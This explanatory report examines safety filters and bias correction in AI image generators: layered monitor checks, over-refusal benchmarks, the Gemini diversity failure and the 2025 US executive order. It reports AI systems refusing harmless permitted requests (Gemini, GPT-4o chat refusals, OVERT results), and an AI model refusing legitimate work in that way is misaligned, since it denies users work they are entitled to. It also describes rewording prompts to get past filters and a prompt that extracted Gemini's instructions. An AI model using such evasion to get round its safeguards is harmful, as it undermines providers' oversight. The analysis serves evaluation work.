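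If the monitor finds no violation, the generator makes the image, and the monitor checks it before the user sees it. Any single check can block a request, so a harmless request is refused if even one check wrongly flags it.

A bioweapons expert found that Images 2.0 could, in limited cases, draw infographics accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI responded with a biological-risk policy that the monitor applies to all inputs and outputs. For Images 2.5, OpenAI had the model write its reasoning and answers to biology questions inside a picture, then graded the answers. The model stayed below the company's threshold for high biological risk, but OpenAI kept the policy as a precaution. The policy may block a teacher's request for a diagram of how a toxin works.

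### What the checks catch

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce pictures that break its policies. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, with the share of unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 for comparison. All figures are percentages of prompts.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, Images 2.0 |
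|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 1.64 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 2.45 |
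| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 2.08 |

Prompts in most categories usually produced a harmless picture, but only about one in ten sexual prompts did, so the protection there came almost entirely from blocking. Harmless users, including our leaflet's author, would therefore probably suffer most from a badly placed boundary in this category.

The fall in unsafe pictures from 1.64 to 1.09 per cent is not statistically significant, and neither is the change in any single category. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, on which Sunburst would have shown one unsafe picture and Images 2.0 four. Those for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, on which Sunburst would have shown none and Images 2.0 one. The evidence is stronger for the rise in safe pictures from 75.2 to 77.0 per cent and the fall in blocks from 23.1 to 21.9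 per cent, although OpenAI did not adjust its significance tests for the number of comparisons. Flare, the other model in the release, had fewer blocks than Sunburst, at 19.2 per cent, and slightly more unsafe pictures, at 1.41 per cent.

The April 2026 test of Images 2.0 shows what each layer contributes. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from adversarial prompts and had a grading model judge each one ten times. By consensus, 685 of the pictures, or 22.0 per cent, broke the rules. The company then measured how many of those 685 each layer would have stopped:

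| Layer | Violating pictures caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Image checks | 598 | 87.3% |
| Prompt checks | 529 | 77.2% |
| Either or both | 658 | 96.1% |

The prompt checks caught 60 pictures that the image checks missed, which reduced the number that got through from 87 to 27. To see why developers stack imperfect checks, suppose that check $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of harmful requests and wrongly stops a share $f_i$ of harmless ones. If the checks make their mistakes independently, then

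$$\text{harmful requests missed}=\prod_i m_i,\qquad \text{harmless requests stopped}=1-\prod_i(1-f_i)$$

If three checks each missed 20 per cent of harmful requests and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 0.8 per cent. If each also blocked 3 per cent of harmless requests, together they would block 8.7 per cent. Real checks are not independent. The two layers of Images 2.0 missed 12.7 and 22.8 per cent of violating pictures, so independent mistakes would have let 2.9 per cent through, but the actual figure was 3.9 per cent. Some harmful pictures are evidently hard for both layers to detect.

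Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a safe one, and only 6.7 per cent of its pictures broke the rules before any filtering. The filters caught a smaller share of those, 87.5 per cent, perhaps because the thinking mode had already eliminated the blatant cases. After filtering, the two modes were almost equally safe, at 99.2 per cent for thinking and 99.1 per cent for standard. Changing a request in this way is a less noticeable kind of refusal, because the user still gets a picture, though it may not be the one they asked for.

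These rates depend on the test. In April, Images 2.0 let through about 0.9 per cent of adversarial prompts in standard mode. In September, when OpenAI used it as the baseline, it let through 1.64 per cent. OpenAI warns both times that such prompts do not represent ordinary use.

### The price of another refusal

Every prompt in the two 2026 tests was meant to produce a forbidden picture, so a system that refused all requests would have scored perfectly. In the September results, OpenAI marks a higher share of blocks as better. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no figure for over-refusal, so readers can't tell from them how many harmless requests the prompt checks stopped to catch those 60 extra pictures.

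OpenAI did publish such figures in March 2025, when it launched image generation in GPT-4o. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the system with and without refusals by the chat model, which can decline to start the image generator. Both versions kept the other checks, on the prompt and the finished picture. The first set of tests came from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With chat refusals, the score for avoiding unsafe output rose from 0.955 to 0.971, and the score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856. The table gives these scores, and those from two other sets, as percentages of failures.

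| Test set | Unsafe output, without chat refusals | Unsafe output, with | Over-refusal, without | Over-refusal, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' conversations | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Machine-written conversations | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Prompts based on real use | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In the outside testers' conversations, the extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe outputs and more than doubled the over-refusals. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of failure is, since wrongly refusing to make a birthday card does little harm, while a sexual picture of a real person can do lasting damage.

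Over-refusal rose most for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, from 8.3 to 20.5 per cent in the outside testers' set, while unsafe output fell from 8.6 to 4.8 per cent. For erotic content, over-refusal rose only from 8.8 to 11.6 per cent. OpenAI's policy generally permits violence in art and fiction but restricts graphic, photorealistic violence in certain contexts, and it permits hateful symbols for educational or critical purposes. The chat model has to apply these distinctions before the image is generated, so it has to predict how bloody a battle scene will be.

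On prompts based on real use, the extra layer made little difference to either score, presumably because few ordinary requests are borderline. Oddly, the share of unsafe output was higher on this set than on the two adversarial ones. OpenAI drew the set from across its safety categories to represent production use, so the low over-refusal rate is some reassurance about ordinary users. Even a low rate affects many people, though, because people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026). If one picture were wrongly blocked for every thousand made, that would be 4 million a week.

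Developers sometimes accept false alarms on purpose. When image generation in GPT-4o launched, the system did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children, and a classifier checked whether uploaded pictures showed children. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. On a test set of almost 4,000 pictures, it recognised 97 per cent of the realistic children but only 77.6 per cent of the realistic adults, and one in five of the pictures it labelled as a realistic child was something else. The test set contained more realistic children than adults. Ordinary uploads probably contain far more adults, so adults would make up a larger share of the false alarms there. For example, the classifier could mistake a young-looking colleague in the leaflet author's photograph for a child. Most people would probably accept such errors to protect children, but they are still over-refusals,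 and they affect some people more than others.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Each company bases its tests on its own policy. To compare companies, *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 4,600 prompts, in nine categories, that seem dangerous but ask for something harmless. One prompt asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft.

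They started from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for language models that includes harmless questions likely to trigger a refusal. GPT-4o sorted these questions by category, then Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each one into an image request and wrote variations. The original questions about violence and discrimination were too mild, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those categories from a template with examples.

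This process sometimes produced harmful requests by accident. For example, a harmless question about how forgery works became a request for a picture of someone forging a signature on a cheque. The researchers therefore had Gemini label every prompt again and discarded those it labelled harmful. They also had a sample of 100 prompts per category checked by hand, and in every category people agreed with more than 92 per cent of Gemini's "harmless" labels. A small share of the refusals that the benchmark counts as errors may therefore be correct.

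The last step removed prompts that were too obviously safe. Cheng and colleagues ran each prompt eight times through Chameleon-7B, a unified model, and kept those it refused often enough. The refusal rates below therefore apply to borderline requests and would be far lower for ordinary ones.

For comparison, the researchers used Gemini to rewrite a sample of the prompts into 1,785 harmful counterparts. They then tested four generators, including DALL·E 3 both through the API, which developers' software uses, and through ChatGPT. They counted an error message or a blacked-out picture as a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused in each category, out of 200 prompts, or 100 for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT.

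| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of individuals | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Public information about organisations | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
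| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical and unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| **Average, harmless prompts** | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| **Average, harmful prompts** | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |

These systems have since been replaced, so the figures describe filters as they were in 2025, but they still show how much a filter's design affects what it blocks. FLUX1.1 Pro, which the researchers ran at its lowest safety tolerance, relied on checking the finished picture. It refused most harmless prompts about violence but only 5.1 per cent of harmful prompts about organisations' confidential information, a kind of harm that is hard to see in a picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5's filter compared each picture with a fixed list of mainly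 sexual concepts and blocked almost nothing else.

DALL·E 3 refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through the API. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same kinds of filter in both places but set them more strictly for the general public. The difference may since have reversed for some requests, though the evidence for this is a single anecdote. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complains that OpenAI's API rejects image requests that ChatGPT accepts, even with moderation set to low.

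### Is the trade-off fixed?

To compare safety with over-refusal, Cheng and colleagues counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or if a majority of three vision-language models classified its picture as harmless. They plotted the rate of safe responses against the refusal rate on harmless prompts, with one point for each system in each of four broad groups of harm. Systems that avoided more harmful pictures also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The points followed a rising curve, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean that both rates put the points in exactly the same order.

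Despite the correlation, a model can be safer than others and still refuse fewer harmless prompts. Through the API, DALL·E 3 responded safely to 67.4 per cent of harmful prompts and refused 18.5 per cent of harmless ones. Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro responded safely to fewer harmful prompts, 57.5 and 62.2 per cent, and refused more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues credit DALL·E 3's text filter, which uses a language model. Making the same filter stricter, as OpenAI apparently did in ChatGPT, blocks more prompts of both kinds. Improving safety without refusing more harmless prompts requires a filter that better distinguishes between the two.

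Some filters barely distinguished harmless prompts from harmful ones. For illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74.0 per cent of harmless prompts and 67.0 per cent of harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 and 58.4 per cent. One refused prompt described a video game in which the player plans heroin-smuggling routes. Its harmful counterpart, which was accepted, described people in a warehouse planning such routes on a map. Both prompts mention heroin, so a keyword filter would have blocked both, while a filter that took account of context would have blocked only the warehouse prompt.

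The benchmark's line between harmless and harmful requests is open to dispute. It counts educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, but a provider may choose to forbid all such pictures, and enforcing that policy is not over-refusal in the usual sense. The vision-language models also classified some pictures made from the "harmless" prompts as harmful, on average 5 to 11 per cent depending on the system, and as many as 24.5 per cent for copyright with FLUX1.1 Pro. A harmless request can therefore still produce a picture that a careful provider would rather not show. Cheng and colleagues deal with part of this problem by letting developers change the instructions that generate the prompts. When they limited permitted works to those of dead authors, the prompts changed from video-game assets to *Hamlet* and paintings by Van Gogh.

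### Rewording a request to get it accepted

If a filter reacts to particular words, rewording the prompt might get a harmless request through. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts from two categories, then checked by hand whether each new version kept the original meaning.

| Category | Meaning kept | Refused by Imagen 3, before and after | Refused by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, before and after | Refused by FLUX1.1 Pro, before and after |
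|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0 → 50.5% | 36.5 → 7.0% | 62.0 → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0 → 2.0% | 74.0 → 3.0% | 72.5 → 46.0% |

When rewriting prompts, Gemini sometimes kept the sensitive words and added a harmless context, such as a scientific or educational purpose, which usually preserved the meaning. At other times it replaced the sensitive words with vaguer ones, which could remove the subject of the picture. For example, a poster warning about heroin would lose its point if Gemini changed "heroin" to "a substance".

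For prompts about illegal activities, the lower refusal rates are misleading. Imagen 3 accepted 52 per cent of the original prompts and 98 per cent of the rewritten ones, but only 44 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Rewriting every prompt would therefore have reduced the number of users who got the picture they wanted. Rewriting only refused prompts would avoid that loss, but the rewriter would still need to know which part of the request the user cared about.

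### From blanket refusals to specific harms

OpenAI used technical measures to stop DALL·E 3 from generating any picture of a public figure. With GPT-4o, it changed its approach and allowed pictures of adult public figures by default, with the same safeguards as for other real people and a way for public figures to opt out. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025).

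Jang argues that broad bans feel safest to the people who write them because the worst case is easy to imagine. The benefits of a permissive rule are harder to see. They include small pleasures, such as jokes between friends, and uses that nobody at the company has thought of, which never come about if the system refuses. Jang thinks employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create.

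A refusal can also cause offence. Earlier systems declined requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that something was wrong with being heavy or Asian. Jang prefers better detection of harmful uses of swastikas and other hate symbols to a complete ban, which would also block their use in teaching history. The company chose stricter limits for users under 18. Jang acknowledges that some people would see the new policy as lowering standards.

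The March 2025 figures support the point about unseen benefits, since the chat model turned away many requests that the policy allowed when it was able to refuse. Some harms are just as hard to see. A person in a fake picture may never find out about it, or may do so only after it has spread. An opt-out list helps a well-known person with staff to manage their image more than it helps a schoolteacher whose pupil has uploaded a photograph. The approach also depends on checks that can tell a lesson about Nazism from propaganda, and the *OVERT* results show that filters of that period failed at easier distinctions.

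Less than a year later, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, caused a scandal because it had too few limits. In January 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, citing reports that people had used Grok to create undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. X then announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The people in the pictures had not asked for them, so a measure of user satisfaction would have missed the harm to them.

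X's new rule targets a specific harm, as Jang recommends, so the case supports setting such limits before release rather than refusing whole subjects. But even a narrow rule can block harmless requests. In the first-aid leaflet example, it could block the edited photograph of a colleague who had agreed to pose, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented.

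## Tuning for diversity and the Gemini failure of February 2024

When a prompt such as "a doctor" doesn't specify sex or skin colour, image generators often produce a more lopsided mix of people than exists in real life. Filters that block images don't correct this imbalance. Developers have tried to correct it, but Google's attempt failed so publicly in February 2024 that the company stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people.

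### Who appears when the prompt doesn't say

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, measured the skew for jobs. They used four generations of Stable Diffusion, from 1.5 to 3 Medium, to generate 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations from five neutral phrasings. Software classified the apparent sex of each person and agreed with a human check on 48 of 50 pictures. Men appeared in 76.4 per cent of the 8,000. The table compares some of the results with US labour statistics.

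| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | Women in the pictures, lowest and highest of the four generators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 22 | 0–3 |
| Engineer | 16 | 3–4 |
| Pilot | 9 | 2–20 |
| Scientist | 48 | 1–18 |
| Teacher | 74 | 17–55 |
| Social worker | 82 | 20–55 |
| Hair stylist | 92 | 30–48 |

Job stereotypes cannot explain all of this. A generator that followed them would draw hair stylists as women, but all four drew more men, so the generators must also have a general default towards men. Newer versions did not steadily reduce the share of men, which was 77.0 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81.0 for SDXL and 70.1 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. SDXL's figure may be less reliable, because Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, half the width and height for which SDXL was built. They also compared the pictures with the workforce, not the training data,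 so they cannot tell whether the generators copied a skew in the data or exaggerated it.

Recent commercial generators also have strong defaults, though not always the same ones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), by a researcher at the University of Bologna, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic", sent 1,600 times to each model. More than 96 per cent of the pictures showed white people. Google's model produced more women than men, while OpenAI's produced more men. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared pictures with census data and found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5 per cent, including "a person from Baltimore".

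Pictures of groups are more varied. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026), GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 usually gave the members of a software team different skin tones. GPT Image 2 showed no significant bias toward men in these pictures, and Imagen 4's bias was much weaker than in its pictures of a single engineer. Testing a generator only on pictures of teams could therefore miss most of the skew.

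### Changing the data, the weights or the prompt

One remedy is to rebalance the training data. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2 after its own safety filter had made the skew worse. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, removing violent and sexual pictures reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent. A test model trained on the remaining pictures drew "a ceo" almost exclusively as a man. OpenAI then trained a classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and multiplied that picture's training loss by

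$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, pictures like it are four times as common there as in the filtered collection, so each one that remains gets four times the weight. With these weights, the frequencies of both words came within about 1 per cent of their original values. The method only undid the filter's effect. The original collection already led to more pictures of male than female chief executives, and OpenAI did not try to correct that. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company also narrowed its filters for the next model, partly to reduce the bias against pictures of women.

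Fine-tuning can instead move a trained generator towards a chosen mix of people. An ordinary reward scores each picture separately, so it cannot measure the mix. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Shen and colleagues that applies a loss to the distribution. If eight of ten doctors are men and the target is half, the method pushes some pictures towards women and is designed to keep them matching the prompt. Another method, Fair Diffusion, does not change the weights but steers each picture towards "male" or "female" during denoising. Friedrich and colleagues warn that both kinds of method tend to add variety even where the prompt rules it out.

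The easiest remedy is to add words to the prompt. In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique for DALL·E 2 that it applied "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without giving race or gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not say how the technique worked.

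Outsiders used unfinished sentences to work out that OpenAI was adding words to DALL-E 2 prompts. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", presumably because the hidden word was at the end of the prompt. A spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that OpenAI added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022).

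Such a rule depends on what counts as underspecified. A prompt for a pope mentions neither race nor sex, so a system that checks only for such words could depict the pope as a woman, although the Catholic Church allows only men to be pope.

For DALL·E 3, ChatGPT already expanded short requests into detailed prompts. Pictures from an early trial had mostly shown people who were white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe more varied people. On OpenAI's own test of whether rewritten prompts followed its guidelines, the new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewrite by another language model raised it to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without that step, partly because it would have slowed the system down. Early versions rewrote too much, at times adding people to scenes or giving human traits to nonhuman things.

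Words added to a prompt affect generators differently. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that they made Imagen 4's pictures much more diverse but DALL·E 3's only slightly more diverse. Grok 2 often overcorrected, making its pictures uniform again.

### From launch to pause and return

Google added image generation to Gemini at the beginning of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 generator. Soon afterwards, the AI specialist Peter Gostev published a prompt that made Gemini reveal its instructions for generating images. According to McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, Gostev observed that Google's system explicitly added ethnicities when it modified a request.

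About two weeks later, users were sharing Gemini's pictures of historical figures with the wrong ethnicity or sex. Gemini had drawn Vikings and America's Founding Fathers as people of various races, popes as women, and soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms as Black or Asian. It also refused some requests to depict white people. On 21 February Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Gemini, said that showing a wide range of people was generally a good thing but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people the next day, describing the stop as a pause. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, had by then called the company "woke".

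On 23 February, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes for the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some prompts because it wrongly treated harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan said that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group, and that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

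In August 2024, Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people with a newer generator, Imagen 3, starting with some paying subscribers. In a statement quoted by the San Francisco news site SFist, Google credited extensive testing by its own staff and independent experts, but did not mention how Gemini rewrote prompts.

### Where the fault lay

It is unclear from Raghavan's word "tuned" which part of the system Google changed. He could have meant that Google fine-tuned Imagen 2, fine-tuned Gemini, added a written instruction, or did some combination of these. Four months earlier, OpenAI had used the same word for new written instructions to ChatGPT.

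Most of the outside evidence points to altered prompts. Besides Gostev's discovery, Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) notes that the text Gemini supplied with some pictures suggested that requests were being secretly rewritten. It also argues that a system that had learned what Nazi uniforms looked like would not depict the soldiers as African without guidance. This is a good argument against blaming the original training data, but it does not show that the prompts were responsible, since a generator fine-tuned to vary faces could also get the uniforms right and the faces wrong. Pirate Wires' *Google's Culture of Fear*, based on interviews with employees, describes a "complicated diversity architecture" behind the tool.

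A reporter for Tom's Guide tried to test Imagen 2 separately from Gemini by using ImageFX, another Google product that gave users access to the image model without going through Gemini. The reporter entered prompts about people in medieval England and got historically accurate pictures. The article, *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, therefore attributes the fault to Gemini's rewording of requests, but notes that Google had not confirmed the instructions involved.

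The ImageFX result makes it unlikely that Imagen 2 always drew historical figures wrongly. But this was one reporter's informal trial on one subject, and Google may have used different versions of Imagen 2 in ImageFX and Gemini. Even if Gemini's rewording of prompts caused all the errors, the trial does not show why Gemini added ethnicities. It could have been instructed to, or it could have learned to do so in fine-tuning. The trial also does not help explain the refusals. Raghavan's remark that the caution grew "over time" fits a series of adjustments better than a single bad instruction.

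The most likely explanation is that Google had Gemini rewrite image prompts to vary the people in them, without an adequate exception for historical subjects. Google could confirm this from its records of the rewritten prompts.

### What diversity prompts cost in accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often added words produce such errors. The study used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2. It could not include Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people.

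GPT-4o first listed historical events and the kinds of people who took part. A program then searched Wikipedia for evidence about each group, and GPT-4o used the passages to record which races or sexes were present and which was dominant. The benchmark has 756 cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Two volunteers checked a sample and judged about 93 per cent of the labels correct.

Each generator then produced images of the participants, from prompts with and without extra words such as "from diverse racial groups", and a classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups. The main accuracy score is the share of the seven groups that the image correctly includes or leaves out. If only White people took part in an event and the image shows White, Black and East Asian faces, five of the seven groups are right and the score is 71 per cent. A second measure counts the surplus groups, here two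 of the seven, or 29 per cent.

The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race, in percentages. Wording A is the phrase about diverse groups. Wording B is the statement that anyone can fill the role regardless of race or skin colour.

| Prompt | Accuracy, wording A | Accuracy, wording B | Surplus, wording A | Surplus, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity words | 64.9 | 64.9 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
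| Diversity words | 56.6 | 56.4 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| Diversity words and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8 | 62.9 | 21.1 | 23.5 |
| Diversity words and facts recalled by a language model | 66.1 | 60.9 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Diversity words and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6 | 69.5 | 15.0 | 14.4 |

The added words increased the average number of wrong groups from about 2.5 to 3 out of seven. DALL·E 3 was already inaccurate without them, though some of the apparent errors may come from the face classifier. Stable Diffusion 2 started at a similar accuracy, 63.7 per cent, and fell less, to 60.8 or 58.6.

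The paper's headline figure, a 182 per cent increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, is less reliable. It is the average of a 57 per cent increase for race and a 307 per cent increase for gender, and one row of the published gender results is identical for both generators, which looks like a copying error.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to give the rewriter facts about who took part in the event. A language model produces these facts from memory or from retrieved Wikipedia passages, and they go into the prompt along with the request for diversity. The method was less dependable without retrieval. Even when the model had correctly concluded that only men took part in an event, the diversity request could lead it to plan ways of changing that. Retrieval gave the best results, better than the original prompts, but it had an advantage because it searched Wikipedia in the same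 way as the program that produced the correct answers.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, prove that some trade-off is unavoidable when a single question has one right answer. Suppose there are $k$ possible groups and the model picks the right one with frequency $a$. The evenness of its answers, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

$$g_k(a)=-\frac{1-a}{\log k}\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}-\frac{a\log a}{\log k}$$

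With two groups, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time can reach an evenness of at most 0.72, and one that is always right must score 0. Under the theorem, a model can still produce both varied images of doctors and accurate images of popes, because those are different requests. Huang and colleagues therefore test two kinds of prompt. Some ask for a fact, such as a portrait of the group with the highest value on a US statistic. Others describe an everyday situation in which group statistics should not determine who an individual is. Of the four image generators they tested, DALL·E 3 did best.

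Friedrich and colleagues built the DivBench benchmark around the same distinction. Of its 60 prompts, 20 (such as "farmer") leave race and sex open, 20 (such as "pope") fix the person's sex, and 20 (such as "Maasai person") fix race. Each generator made 100 pictures per prompt. Precision falls when a generator shows groups that don't fit the prompt, and recall falls when it leaves out groups that do. A generator that draws popes of both sexes gets a precision of one half for that prompt, while one that draws only male farmers gets a recall of one half.

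In the results, published in July 2025, most generators made the opposite mistake to Gemini's. Imagen 3, DALL·E 3, FLUX and the Stable Diffusion models rarely added the wrong groups but left out many that belonged. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but added more wrong groups than the others. It still came first on the combined score, which counts both mistakes equally, though a user who asked for an image of a pope might consider one mistake worse than the other.

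The best results came from a rewriter that considers the prompt before adding to it. Friedrich and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, complete a sentence about the sex and descent of the person requested, repeated this several times and took the majority answer. Adding the resulting words to the prompt gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 higher precision and recall than Firefly. The benchmark is small, and some of its labels are debatable, such as treating "Roman legionary" as determining a person's race when the legions recruited around the Mediterranean. *FairImagen* (2025) corrects the bias without rewording the prompt. It kept historically male roles male, while a prompt-based method introduced women.

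### What a fair default would be

Even a prompt rewriter that handles every request for a pope correctly needs a rule for what mix of people to show as doctors. OpenAI's 2022 weights followed the world's population, which would make most firefighters Asian and might surprise users in Ohio. Gupta and Brown compare generated pictures with the US workforce. Others favour equal shares for each group. According to McKay, Adobe used the ethnicities common in the region given in a user's profile unless the prompt named one.

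For some jobs, the choice between matching the workforce and showing equal numbers of men and women hardly affects what a developer should do next. Women make up 22 per cent of US programmers, but Stable Diffusion draws almost none, so either standard calls for more. The choice matters more for nurses. Men are 13 per cent of registered nurses in the United States, and equal shares would show almost four times as many men as matching the workforce would.

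Supporters of a varied default argue that it serves users better. Raghavan argued that people all over the world use Gemini, and that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* adds that a chatbot often does not know who is asking or whom they expect to see, so showing several kinds of people makes it more likely that one of the pictures will suit. Without adjustment, the generator's output reflects whichever pictures the developer happened to collect, so it is not a neutral alternative.

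Opponents object to a company quietly altering what people asked for. Ryan Carrier, who heads the AI certification body ForHumanity, told Tom's Guide that the filter resembled affirmative action and could be illegal under recent US court rulings. Those rulings concerned real people and probably do not extend to imaginary ones. The investor Paul Graham called the pictures a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic culture. Ben Thompson, in his newsletter Stratechery, had some sympathy for showing varied people in imagined scenes but none for changing actual history. Google agreed with its critics about changing history, and much of the anger was about pictures that neither side defended.

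Another objection is that rewording prompts treats only a symptom. In New Scientist, Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called OpenAI's 2022 change a "sticking plaster" because it does not change the culture that produced the training data. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, also doubt whether changing prompts will be enough without more diverse data.

OpenAI conceded in the DALL·E 3 system card that its default might not match the demographic make-up of any specific culture or region. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) instead lets users choose the standard. A language model looks up the make-up of an occupation in a place the user names, records its sources and confidence, and writes prompts in those proportions. For one request for a doctor, it returned 55.2 per cent White, 19.7 Asian, 5.8 Black and 19.3 other. If it finds no good figures, it uses equal shares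 of skin types. Users can see the standard, but the proportions only appear over many pictures, so someone who wants a single picture of a doctor would do better to describe the person they want.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The Gemini pictures came up again in US policy with President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order cites a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It names no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identifies the 2024 cases as Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine. The order attributes the pictures to a model "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy", but the public evidence fits altered prompts at least as well as training.

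The order applies only to what the federal government buys. Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the visibility requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt. An instruction to diversify every picture might therefore pass if the vendor published it, but would be hard to defend if it were secret.

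The order's first example is about pictures, but the order defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses, which excludes systems that only generate images. The White House budget office addressed those systems in its guidance of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The guidance directs agencies to apply it to image generators "where practicable" when they decide which documents to require.

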